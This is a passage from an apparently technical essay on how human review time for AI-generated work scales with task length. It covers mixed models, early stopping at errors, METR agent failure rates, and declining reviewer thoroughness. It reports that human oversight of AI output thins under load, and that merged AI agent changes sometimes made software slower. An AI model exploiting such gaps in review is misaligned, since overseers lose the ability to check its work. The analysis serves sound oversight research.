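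A mixed model treats the reviewers' intercepts as random draws from a bell curve. It can produce an estimate even in this case, but only by assuming that reviewers' speed is unrelated to the length of their tasks, which is in doubt. Some bias remains even if each reviewer handles several lengths. Suppose the times in the 0.6 example are the expected values of noisy reviews, and that log times vary as much between reviewers as between one person's reviews of equally long tasks. The mixed model then gives an exponent of about 0.71 with two reviews per person and about 0.92 with twenty. Adding each reviewer's average log length to the regression, or estimating the intercepts without assuming a bell curve, brings the exponent back to 1.

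Reviewers may also differ in how steeply their review time grows. The model can allow for this with a separate slope for each reviewer j:

ln T = (ln k + uⱼ) + (β + sⱼ) ln L + e

Here uⱼ makes a reviewer slower or faster at every length, and sⱼ raises or lowers her exponent.

Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, used a model of this type to test whether radiologists take longer when software puts more warning marks on a mammogram. Ten radiologists read 1,832 mammograms, and no two read the same one. Cases were not randomly assigned, but they all came from weekend sessions, when an on-call radiologist comes in to read the screening mammograms waiting since Friday afternoon. Which radiologist read a case therefore probably depended more on the rota than on the case.

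Schwartz and colleagues measured reading time as the interval between signing one report and signing the next, leaving out each day's first report and any unusually long intervals. This is much closer to active time than the time measures used in code review. Each additional mark increased the median reading time by 4.35% for a typical radiologist, and by between 1.74% and 7.03% for 95% of radiologists. The standard deviation of the radiologists' slopes was therefore about 30% of their average. An earlier analysis of the same data tested each radiologist separately and found no effect, because there were too few cases per person. Schwartz and colleagues detected the effect by combining all ten radiologists in a mixed model.

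The study also gives a rough exponent for expert reading time, with length measured in images. Each extra image added 8.7% to the median time, so going from four images to eight multiplies it by 1.40, an exponent of 0.48. This estimate holds the number of marks constant, so the full exponent is higher if additional images bring additional marks. The model assumed that the effect of an image was the same for every radiologist.

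If exponents for review time varied as much as the effect of a mark, individual exponents would range from 0.4 to 1.6 around an average of 1. Marks are too different from task length for this range to be a forecast, but variation this large would affect how many reviewers a study needs. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between reviewers, ten reviewers would give the average exponent a 95% margin of error of at least 0.19, however many tasks each reviewed. Forty reviewers would reduce it to about 0.09.

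### Separating the task from the person

Educational testing has a model for exactly this separation. Van der Linden (2006), in *A Lognormal Model for Response Times on Test Items*, gives each test question a parameter for the time it demands and each person a parameter for speed. The idea behind it is that time equals labour divided by speed. With λᵢ for the log of the labour that task i demands and τⱼ for the log speed of person j,

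ln Tᵢⱼ = λᵢ − τⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Van der Linden illustrates why both parameters are necessary with two sums, the second of which has more numbers to add. If one person solves the first in 9 seconds and another solves the second in 13, we can't conclude that the second person is slower, because the second sum takes longer, even though it is hardly more difficult for anyone who can do the first. In four test programmes, the correlation between questions' difficulty and their time demand was 0.65, 0.51, 0.30 and −0.33, so a difficulty rating is an unreliable substitute for the time demand.

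To estimate the review-time exponent with this model, a researcher would:

1. Set the average log speed of the reviewers to zero, because adding the same amount to every λ and every τ changes nothing.
2. Estimate λ for each task, which is the log time an average reviewer would need for it.
3. Regress λ on log task length.

Shared tasks make the second step possible. In the 0.6 example, A and B have none, so we can't tell whether B is fast or B's tasks need little review time. If A also reviewed the 4-hour task and took 48 minutes to B's 24, we would know that B is twice as fast. A reviewer of average speed would then take 8.5, 17, 34 and 68 minutes on the four tasks, and the exponent would be 1. If review times are noisy, one shared task isn't enough, but reviewers still don't all have to review every task. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes software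 that fits the model when each person gets only some of the questions by design.

The model assumes that each person works at a constant speed. If reviewers hurry through long work, the estimated demand of the long tasks falls, and so does the exponent. Researchers can't tell from review times alone whether a long task needs less checking per hour or just gets less. Van der Linden points out that they can demonstrate a person's trade-off between speed and accuracy only by making that person speed up or slow down.

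### Order, practice and fatigue

A reviewer's speed can also change during a session, and if the long tasks always come last, this change can be mistaken for an effect of length. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 64.4 by the 20th woman and 55.1 by the 200th. Breaks only partly reversed the decrease.

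In one arm of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both got faster, which suggests that the speedup did not come from differences between women whose cases were read early in a session and those whose cases were read later. Reading time also fell when Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length. This suggests that the decrease did not arise because fast readers chose longer sessions and were the only ones left at the 200th case.

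Suppose reviewers in a study of review time speed up by a similar amount, taking 25% less time by the end of the session for the same work. If they review one-hour tasks at the start and 16-hour tasks at the end, a true exponent of 1 would be estimated as 0.90. With the long tasks first, the estimate would be 1.10.

The speed-up may be much smaller for other work. In the accountancy exam, which presented questions in random order, van der Linden reports that people spent at most 1.3 seconds longer on early questions, while the average question took about a minute. *Time Is Money* found no significant decrease in CT reporting times over its observation period. Reviewing a few long reports may be unlike any of these tasks, so a study should still balance the order of the reports.

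With two lengths, half the reviewers start with the short task and half with the long one. With four, a researcher can divide the reviewers into four groups:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 3 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 8 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 hours |

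In the table, every task length appears once in each position and comes directly after every other length once. But the table doesn't balance how long reviewers have already worked. A reviewer is probably more tired after reviewing an 8-hour task than after reviewing a one-hour task. Putting each long review on a separate day would reduce this problem.

The design needs to balance only the practice and fatigue that carry over from one task to the next. Practice and fatigue within a single long review are part of how length affects review time, so the exponent should include them. For example, it should reflect the time a reviewer saves on the last chapter of a report because she has got used to its notation.

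Statistical models can also allow for changes in speed. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) extends van der Linden's model by letting response times shift up or down after a point that differs for each person. This could help identify reviewers who start to rush towards the end of a session. But if the changes are large and systematic, van der Linden recommends redesigning the test instead of complicating the model. This also makes sense for a review experiment, since the researcher controls the order of the reviews and the breaks.

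### Whose exponent is it?

Random assignment makes the comparison between lengths fair for the people who took part. Whether the result applies to other people depends on how the researcher recruited the participants. Schwartz and colleagues treated their radiologists as a random sample so that their conclusions would extend to other radiologists, but all ten worked at one institution and had agreed to take part. In a review experiment, people who dislike long reviews are the most likely to refuse, and they may have the highest exponents.

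A company that always gives its long work to the same senior staff needs their exponent, not the average for everyone. One that plans to spread long work over the whole team needs to know both the average exponent and how much exponents differ between people. Suppose two reviewers each need 15 minutes to review a one-hour task, but one has an exponent of 0.8 and the other 1.2. They would need 14.5 and 110 hours to review a 160-hour task. If they share such tasks equally, the average review takes 62 hours, while a budget based on their average exponent of 1 would be 40 hours.

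## What if reviewers stop at the first serious error?

Even a reviewer chosen by lottery may not read the whole piece. If she finds on page 4 of a 60-page report that it rests on invented data, she can reject it and stop reading. The recorded time then covers only four pages but enters the regression as the time for 60. Longer pieces have more places where such an error can occur, so early stopping shortens long reviews more than short ones and lowers the estimated exponent.

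### How stopping flattens the curve

Suppose that each unit of length takes b minutes to check, so that a full review takes bL, and that serious errors occur at a constant rate λ per unit of length. The reviewer reads in order, notices every serious error and stops at the first. The chance that she gets as far as position x is the chance that nothing before x is seriously wrong, which is e^(−λx). Adding up these chances over the whole piece gives the length she reads on average, and multiplying by b gives the time:

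expected review time = b ∫₀ᴸ e^(−λx) dx = b(1 − e^(−λL))/λ

For short pieces this is close to bL. For long ones it levels off at b/λ, the time she needs on average to reach the first error in a piece that never ends. The local exponent is

λL / (e^(λL) − 1)

The exponent is 0.95 at λL = 0.1 and 0.31 at λL = 2. At the length where half the pieces have no serious errors, e^(λL) is 2 and the exponent is ln 2, or 0.69. The table uses invented values. It assumes that each hour of work takes 12 minutes to check and that half of all 8-hour pieces have no serious errors.

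| Task length | Free of serious errors | Full review | Average time with early stopping | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.96 |
| 4 hours | 71% | 48 minutes | 41 minutes | 0.84 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 96 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.69 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 192 minutes | 104 minutes | 0.46 |
| 32 hours | 6% | 384 minutes | 130 minutes | 0.18 |

A least-squares line through the logarithms of the average review times for tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours has a slope of 0.80. The line predicts 12 hours of review for a 160-hour task. That is far from both the 32 hours a full review would take and the 2.3 hours a reviewer who stops at the first serious error would need on average.

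Stopping can also hide superlinear growth. In the earlier illustration of the interaction model, a full review of a 160-hour task took 186 hours. With the error rate in the table, a reviewer who checks each new part against all the earlier ones as she reads, and stops at the first serious error, spends an average of 4.2 hours on the same task.

### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The constant rate is convenient, and there is also an argument for it. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. We would expect this if a task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task. METR's 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, λ is ln 2 divided by that half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance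 of success.

The hypothesis predicts that an agent's 50% horizon should be about three times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a factor of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found factors of 4 to 6. Human success also fell more slowly than the hypothesis predicts. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate implies 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%.

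Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting to length t without failing is

e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale. At k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and at k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord found this convincing and withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Better models had a lower failure rate throughout, while k hardly changed.

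But a falling curve of this kind doesn't show that the rate falls within any task. Suppose each task has a constant rate, with a half-life of 1 hour for half the tasks and 16 hours for the rest. In the first hour, 27% of attempts fail. Of those that survive 15 hours, only 4% fail in the next hour, because nearly all the survivors are attempts at the easier tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's fitted curves don't even rule out a rate that rises within each task. Hamilton had already noted that length and difficulty are strongly correlated in these data.

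Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether the rate is constant within tasks. If it is, the chance that two independent attempts at a t-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a 2t-hour task succeeds. If the rate rises within tasks, the matching length is less than 2t. Zhao's median estimate of this length for the strongest models was about 1.3t in METR's older data release and 1.4t in the newer one. When Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, the 95% interval was below 2t for all five of the strongest models in the older release and three of five in the newer. When the analysis used all pairs of attempts but only tasks that people had been timed on, the interval was below 2t for none of ten models in the newer release.

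The inference also assumes that the first hour of a long task is like a one-hour task, which nobody can check with data in which each task has a single length. Without that assumption, the same result could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. There is less evidence about where errors occur within a single piece of work. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematicians marked every step of AI-written solutions and found that the models usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps, which doesn't fit a constant rate either.

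The disagreement matters less for average review time than for the theory of AI failure. If long tasks do begin like short ones, and reviewers check at a steady pace that is unrelated to the number of errors, then

local exponent = share of reviews that reach the end / average share of the work read

whatever produced the success curve. Where half the pieces are free of serious errors, a constant rate means that reviewers read 72% of the work on average, which gives the exponent of 0.69. With a k of 0.6 the first errors tend to come earlier, reviewers read 66%, and the exponent is 0.76. With a k of 2 they read 81% and it is 0.62. All three are well below the exponent of a full review, which is 1.

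A harder problem is that METR's scores record whether an attempt failed, but not where a reviewer would notice the failure. If an agent never produced the requested file, a reviewer can see that in seconds, even when the task was long. An agent may also make an error early and correct it before the end.

### A better AI raises the measured exponent

As the failure rate λ falls, reviewers reach the end of the work more often and the exponent rises towards its full-review value. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons double every 3.6 months, which would multiply the half-life by ten in a year. Suppose it rises from 2.7 to 27 hours. If the failure rate is constant within a task, the local exponent for 8-hour tasks rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and the average review lengthens from 41 to 87 minutes, even though the reviewer still takes 12 minutes to check each hour of work.

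Someone comparing two studies done a year apart might conclude that AI work had become harder to check. A company that measured its review costs with a weak model would budget too little for reviewing a stronger one's work. If reviews could end early, the exponent is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how often the AI failed at each task length.

### When rejection takes longer than approval

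After finding an error, a reviewer may still have to confirm it, trace its cause and explain it to whoever will fix it. Radiologists face a similar situation when they see something suspicious. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that, in a Norwegian screening trial, the median reading time was 25 seconds for ordinary mammograms of healthy women that every reader had scored as clearly normal, and 88 seconds for mammograms in which the reader correctly detected cancer.

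Difficult images could explain some of that gap. Schwartz and colleagues controlled for the number of images, the number of software marks and breast density, and still found that mammograms needing further imaging took 48% longer than those with nothing to report. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations that an AI had tagged as normal and 99 seconds for those that triggered its warning system. A reviewer who knows the AI's opinion beforehand may partly base their reading time on it, so a difference in time between accepted and rejected work need not come from the errors themselves.

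Studies of people checking AI output don't clearly show whether reviewers stop at the first serious error. Annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong AI suggestions and 55 on right ones, but the items were short, so there was little to skip. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found about 5% more review comments on unmerged AI pull requests than on merged ones, but the unmerged ones were also larger. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which AI agents tried to make software faster, and found that 61% of the rejections came with no written reason.

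Diagnosis affects the exponent less than one might expect. If every rejection adds a fixed d minutes, the expected time becomes

(b/λ + d)(1 − e^(−λL))

Only the constant factor has changed, so the local exponent stays the same. In the table's example, an hour of diagnosis per rejection adds 43% to the average review time at every task length.

The exponent does change if diagnosis takes longer in longer work, as it might when the reviewer has to trace an error back through all the steps that led to it. Suppose she reads every piece to the end, then spends another 12 minutes per hour of work diagnosing the faulty ones. The exponent between 1 and 8 hours is then 1.16 because more of the longer pieces are faulty, even though checking itself is linear. A better AI would lower the measured exponent towards 1.

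Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by logging the time to a decision separately from diagnosis time. Lijo recommends that studies with instrumented reviews report both checking time and repair events. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 professionals at work and found that handing whole tasks to AI slowed people down by 17.7%, largely because of verification and debugging. Only the verification would count as review time, so the total isn't enough. Their recording tool could help separate the two, since it saves mouse and keyboard actions with screenshots and divides them into steps with a stated goal.

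### The same question in search experiments

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people stop searching when they find what they are looking for. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed people a list of one to six digits, then a test digit, and asked them to pull one lever for "yes" if it had been in the list and another for "no" if it had not. If people compared the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, a "no" required s comparisons for a list of s digits. If they also stopped at the match, a "yes" required only (s + 1)/2 on average, because the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Stopping therefore predicts that "yes" times rise half as steeply with list length as "no" times.

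Response times for "yes" and "no" rose almost equally with list length. The overall slope was 37.9 milliseconds per digit, and for lists of two to six digits the "yes" and "no" slopes differed by 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2. A second experiment, in which people kept the same list for many trials, gave a slope of 38.3 milliseconds and again no significant difference. Sternberg concluded that people scan the whole list even after a match, and suggested that interrupting such a fast process to check for a match might take longer than finishing it.

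Comparisons that run at the same time can also take longer as their number grows, so a straight line doesn't prove that people make them one at a time. Sternberg ruled out some of these parallel models, including one in which the comparison times are independent. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed fifty years of alternatives in 2016 and still considered exhaustive scanning the best explanation.

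Searching a picture gives a different result. In an example from Wolfe (2020), each additional item on the screen adds 35 milliseconds to the search when the target is present and 81 when it is absent, a ratio of 2.3. For years researchers took a ratio of about 2 as evidence that people stop at the target and otherwise look at everything. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* objects that the ratio is not reliably 2, particularly with few items, and that people may give up before looking at every item when the target is absent. If they do, the target-absent slope underestimates the time per item in a full search.

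Reviewing a report is more like searching a picture than scanning memory, at least in its incentives, because reviewers can save time by stopping once they find a serious error. The slope test applies here too. An experimenter takes correct pieces of several lengths, puts one serious error at a random position in half of them, and compares how review time rises with length in the two halves. If reviewers stop at the error, each extra hour of work should add half as many minutes of review to the faulty pieces as to the correct ones. If they read on, the slopes should be equal. A fixed time spent writing up the error would raise the line for faulty work without changing its slope.

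The comparison has to use times in minutes and hours, not their logarithms. If a reviewer needs no start-up time and stops halfway through on average at every length, her review time is bL/2, which has an exponent of 1, just like the full review time bL. Stopping early lowers the exponent only when longer pieces contain more errors. If a piece has m errors at random positions, the first comes on average at L/(m + 1), so a 16-hour piece with three errors takes as long to reject, on average, as an 8-hour piece with one.

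A ratio other than one half is harder to interpret. If reviewers miss the error 40% of the time and then read to the end, they read 70% of each faulty piece on average. A leading model of visual search assumes that people check the most target-like items first. If reviewers similarly go straight to the riskiest parts, they stop well before halfway. Sternberg had 144 test trials per person and could average about 95 responses for each point on the graph. No expert will review 144 long reports, so using the slope test for review also requires better records of each reading.

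### Analysing only accepted work

The simplest remedy is to drop the rejected pieces, because a reviewer who accepts a piece has presumably read to the end. The code-review data of Kudrjavets and colleagues already include only accepted work, since they measured the time from submission to merge. If errors occur at random, accepted pieces give an unbiased estimate of the full-review exponent, but few long pieces are accepted. With a half-life of 8 hours, only one 32-hour piece in sixteen is accepted, so ten accepted pieces of that length require 160 submissions.

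Dropping failed work biases the exponent when the AI fails more often at tasks that are also slow to check. Suppose that half the tasks at every length take 6 minutes to check per hour of work and the AI has a half-life of 32 hours on them, while the other half take 18 minutes and the AI's half-life is 4 hours. Full reviews average 12 minutes per hour at every length, so their exponent is 1. Accepted one-hour pieces average 11.5 minutes, close to the 12 for all pieces. Accepted 16-hour pieces average 112 minutes instead of 192, because 92% of them are the quick kind. The exponent between the two lengths falls to 0.82 because dropping the failures removes more of the slow-to-check tasks at longer lengths.

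Zhao found that filtering by outcome also distorts estimates of how failure rates change within tasks. In simulations based on METR's data, removing tasks that all or none of the other models solved shifted the estimate by 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 1 means a constant failure rate. Without the filter, the error was at most about 0.02.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that anyone checked the work. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes and found that nine gave no significant improvement or made the software slower. An agent with a good record in a project had about 70% of its changes accepted, compared with 31–37% for one without. The researchers found no comparable difference linked to the content of the changes or their tests. If maintainers trust an agent with a good record, they may also read its work less closely, and reviews of accepted changes would be quicker for a reason unrelated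 to length.

### Recording how far the reviewer got

A study can keep the rejected pieces if it records where each reviewer stopped. Total review time divided by total length read estimates b, whatever the error rate. In the table, reviewers of 16-hour pieces read 8.7 hours' worth on average in 104 minutes, or about 12 minutes of review per hour of length read. To estimate an exponent, the researcher can regress review time on length read instead of full length.

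A review that stops partway can be counted as a review of a shorter piece if the first four hours of work in a 16-hour piece take as long to check as a whole 4-hour piece. That assumption is reasonable for a list of separate answers but doubtful for a contract whose second clause depends on definitions in an appendix. Reviewers also jump around. Someone who opened every file and read two closely has no single stopping point, so a screen recording is more useful than a page number.

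### Stopped reviews as censored data

If the study recorded only times, survival analysis seems the natural tool. A review that stopped after 40 minutes shows that the full review would have taken more than 40 minutes. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and Foreman's analysis treated changes that were still open in the same way. In the fitted model, a finished review contributes the probability density of its exact time, while a stopped one contributes the probability of a longer time:

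Π f(tᵢ | Lᵢ) over finished reviews × Π P(T > tᵢ | Lᵢ) over stopped reviews

The method is valid only if the time of censoring carries no information about how much longer the review would have taken. Early stopping violates this condition even when errors are completely random, because each error has a fixed position in the work and a slower reviewer takes longer to reach it.

Suppose half the reviewers need 60 minutes to read a piece in full and half need 120, so the true average is 90. Half of the copies have one serious error at a random position. Of the fast reviewers, 50% finish at 60 minutes and the rest have already stopped at an error. Of the slow reviewers, 75% are still reading at 60 minutes. The standard estimate of the share who finish at 60 minutes leaves out reviewers who have already stopped, so it is 50/(50 + 75) = 40% instead of 50%, and the estimated average is 96 minutes.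 If nine copies in ten have an error, the estimated average is 111 minutes. Longer pieces have more errors, so the overestimate grows with length and the estimated exponent is too high. Treating stopped reviews as complete makes the exponent too low.

Giving each reviewer a separate speed removes this problem to the extent that differences in review time come from the reviewers rather than the pieces. A second problem remains if work that is slow to check also has more errors. The reviews that stop early are then the ones that would have taken longest, so the censored model underestimates how long they would have taken.

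METR's data suggest that having the AI attempt each task several times, to get at least one correct piece and one complete review per task, would help less than the success rates imply. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of those data, which Zhao cites, found that repeated attempts by the same model at the same task had either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many of the long tasks would still have no complete review.

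### Asking reviewers to finish

An experimenter can avoid the missing data by telling reviewers to check everything and list every serious error, and by paying them for the full time. In *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians worked this way, and marking every step took more than 500 hours of labour, including three rounds of review. With the values in the table, finishing the review rather than stopping at the first serious error adds 85% to the time for 16-hour pieces and raises it from 2.3 hours to 32 for 160-hour pieces.

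Telling reviewers to finish also changes the task. A reviewer who knows that the work is already unacceptable may skim the rest. If the third step of a proof is wrong, she also needs a rule for judging a ninth step that follows correctly from it. One compromise is to give the instruction to a random half of the reviewers and let the others stop when they normally would. The first group's review times give the exponent for full reviews, the second group's give the exponent in practice, and the difference measures the effect of stopping.

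### When the stopped time is the one to measure

Some purposes don't require a full review. In the second phase of data collection for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled the steps of AI solutions to mathematics problems and stopped as soon as they marked one as wrong. Anyone budgeting for that work needs the time to the first error, which grows with task length at a low exponent.

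A company that rejects faulty work usually still wants the task done. If the AI starts again from scratch each time, with independent errors, an acceptable piece takes e^(λL) attempts on average, and the review time for all of them is

b(e^(λL) − 1)/λ

The local exponent of this total is λL/(1 − e^(−λL)), which is always above 1. For the 16-hour tasks in the table, an average review takes 104 minutes, but reviewing four attempts takes 6.9 hours. The exponent is 0.46 per submission and 1.85 per accepted piece, even though the reviewer works the same way in both cases. If attempts at the same task tend to fail together, as they do in METR's data, the total is larger still. If the AI instead repairs each error without changing the rest, and the reviewer resumes where she stopped, she reads every part once and the total is bL again.

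## Is long work checked as thoroughly as short work?

Reviewers who reach the last page of a long report may have skimmed it. If people spend half as long on each page of a 60-page report as on each page of a 6-page one, the exponent for the time they spend is below 1. But the time needed to check every report equally thoroughly may still grow linearly with length, or faster.

### How skimming produces a low exponent

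A simple formula treats reviewing as a search for errors:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−rT/L)

Here r is a constant that measures how quickly the reviewer notices errors, and T/L is the review time per hour of work. Each additional minute of review finds the same share of the remaining errors, so it finds fewer errors than the minute before.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 15-minute review of a one-hour task finds 80% of the errors. If review time grows as L^0.7, where L is task length, a 16-hour task gets only 6.5 minutes of review per hour of work, and the detection rate falls to 50%. For a 160-hour task, the detection rate is 30%.

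The formula comes from search theory, where it describes an observer who looks steadily without knowing where the target is. Lijo tested it on AI reviewers, which checked one-page briefs containing nine financial figures, one of them wrong. Reviewers that could look up 0, 1, 3 or 9 figures in the original filings caught 0, 32, 48 and 100% of the errors. The formula fitted these results only slightly better than a straight line. With Lijo's fitted constant, it predicts 62% for three lookups and 95% for nine. Nine lookups are enough to check every figure, but the formula never reaches 100%. The test also used only 25 faulty briefs at each lookup limit, and an AI model's lookups may be a poor guide to how a person reads.

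### Two standards, two exponents

The time a review needs depends on the standard it has to meet. One standard is a constant detection rate p. Solving the formula for T gives

T = (L/r) ln(1/(1 − p))

which is proportional to L, so the exponent is 1.

Another standard is a constant expected number of missed errors. Longer work contains more errors, so the reviewer has to find a larger share of them. If there are u errors per hour of work and she may miss m on average, then uL × e^(−rT/L) = m, and

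T = (L/r) ln(uL/m)

Review time now grows as L log L. The local exponent is 1 + 1/ln(uL/m), which is always above 1 and falls slowly towards it as L grows. The table continues the example, with detection rates in brackets.

| Task length | Time grows as L^0.7 | Constant detection rate | Constant number of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes (80%) | 15 minutes (80%) | 15 minutes (80%) |
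| 16 hours | 1.7 hours (50%) | 4 hours (80%) | 10.9 hours (98.8%) |
| 160 hours | 8.7 hours (30%) | 40 hours (80%) | 166 hours (99.9%) |

Under the strictest standard, reviewing the 160-hour task takes longer than doing it. The exponent between 1 and 16 hours is 1.36, even though nobody has checked any part against another. A superlinear exponent therefore doesn't prove the interaction model, because reviewers who take more care over long work also produce one.

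The L log L result relies on the exponential formula, in which the last few errors take very long to find. Suppose instead that a reviewer works through the parts in order and never misses an error in a part she has checked. Her detection rate is then the share of the work she has covered. To miss the same number of errors at every length, she leaves the same small amount unchecked, 12 minutes' worth in this example. Reviewing a 160-hour task takes her 50 hours instead of 166, and the exponent is barely above 1. Real reviewers probably fall between these cases, since they can cover everything once but can also overlook an error on a page they have read.

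Which standard is appropriate depends on what a missed error costs. If each one costs the same to put right later, say C hours, the cheapest policy minimises

T + C × uL × e^(−rT/L)

The minimum is at e^(−rT/L) = 1/(Cur), where the right side doesn't depend on L. The detection rate should therefore be the same at every length, and review time should grow linearly with length. If one missed error ruins the whole piece, as in a mathematical proof, a better standard is to keep the number of missed errors constant across lengths, because this keeps the chance of a ruined piece constant.

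The best policy also depends on how many errors there are. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate lets errors through at the same rate whether the AI is good or bad, as long as checking is worthwhile, so a better AI saves her time but doesn't make the final work more accurate. The same reasoning applies to length. If 16-hour tasks had four times as many errors per hour as one-hour tasks, the best detection rate would rise from 80% to 95%, and the exponent for review time between those lengths would be 1.22.

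### What reviewers found in small and large changes

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*. They asked 50 software developers, nearly all professionals, to review three changes to a text editor. The researchers had added errors, so they knew what there was to find. Reviewers took as long as they thought necessary and could pause the clock, so the recorded times are much closer to active time than those in most code-review data.

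| Change | Lines shown | Changed parts | Errors | Average review time | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 minutes | 59% |
| Large A | 490 | 15 | 9 | 23.9 minutes | 35% |
| Large B | 233 | 21 | 10 | 26.9 minutes | 35% |

Large change A has twice as many lines as large change B but took less time to review, probably because much of it is code that the author had only moved. When size is measured in lines, the exponent for time spent is 0.37 from the small change to A and 0.57 from the small change to B. Measuring size by the number of changed parts gives more consistent exponents, 0.64 and 0.59.

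Reviewers would have needed about twice as long to find 59% of the errors in the large changes, 49 minutes for A and 55 for B, according to a rough estimate from the detection formula. With these times, and with length measured in changed parts, the exponents become 1.09 and 0.96. The same data are therefore compatible with the time spent growing clearly more slowly than length and the time needed growing roughly in proportion to it.

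This calculation assumes that the errors in all three changes were equally easy to find. Baum and colleagues made a fairer comparison using one type of error, swapped function arguments. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change and 35% of the time in large A. With these rates, the exponent for time needed to reach A is 1.39 if size is measured in changed parts, or 0.81 if it is measured in lines. Three changes are too few to be conclusive, but the difference in thoroughness is large.

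The small change always came first, so its 8.5 minutes include time spent getting used to an unfamiliar program and review tool. This makes both kinds of exponent too low. Fatigue may have had a similar effect, since reviewers spent 30 minutes on their first large change and 21 on their second. Another 37 people gave up during a large review. They had less reviewing practice on average, so the results may understate how much thoroughness declines with length in a wider group.

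Baum and colleagues couldn't determine whether reviewers found less in the large changes because they were overloaded or because they made less effort. They reasoned that overload should affect people with a small working memory most, but found no reliable sign of this. More time would help if the cause is low effort, but might not if the cause is overload. Overload would also make the exponent for time needed higher than the calculation suggests.

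Reviewers who spent longer found more errors, but only about 4 more for each additional hour, while the formula predicts about 6.5. The average was 8.5 per hour. Returns may diminish faster than the formula implies, or slower reviewers may be less skilled. The data can't distinguish these explanations because reviewers chose their own times.

### When reviewers have too much to read

Reviewers can also become less thorough when more work is waiting for them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026, but the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed near 50%. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell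 from about 44% to 31%.

A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say, so silent approvals don't prove skimming. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects. Automated review also expanded from about 19% to 84% of pull requests and may have caught some problems that people no longer looked for.

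Reviewers' workload can bias the estimated exponent even if each reviewer's time is linear in length at any given time. The median change at this company became 74% longer over the period. If reviewers under pressure also cut their time per line by a third, the typical review would take only 16% longer, which would give an exponent of 0.27. Fitting a separate intercept for each month would remove most of this bias.

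Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their initial rate for pull requests without detected AI use, and to 36% for those with it. About 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use still got a human review. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline in comments as a sign of reduced attention, but comments per line would also fall if changes got longer and the number of comments on each stayed the same. An earlier study by Bosu and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files.

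Average times can hide the difference between a quick review and no review. In Lijo's experiment, 96% of the AI reviewers that knew the true error rate checked either none or all of the nine figures, although the average number checked rose fairly smoothly with the error rate. Suppose people also tend to check everything or nothing. Reviewers spend 15 minutes per hour of work at every task length, but the share of pieces reviewed falls from 90% for one-hour tasks to 45% for 16-hour tasks. The exponent for average review time is then 0.75 across all pieces, but 1 among those reviewed. Researchers should therefore plot the distribution of review times at each length as well as the average.

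### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

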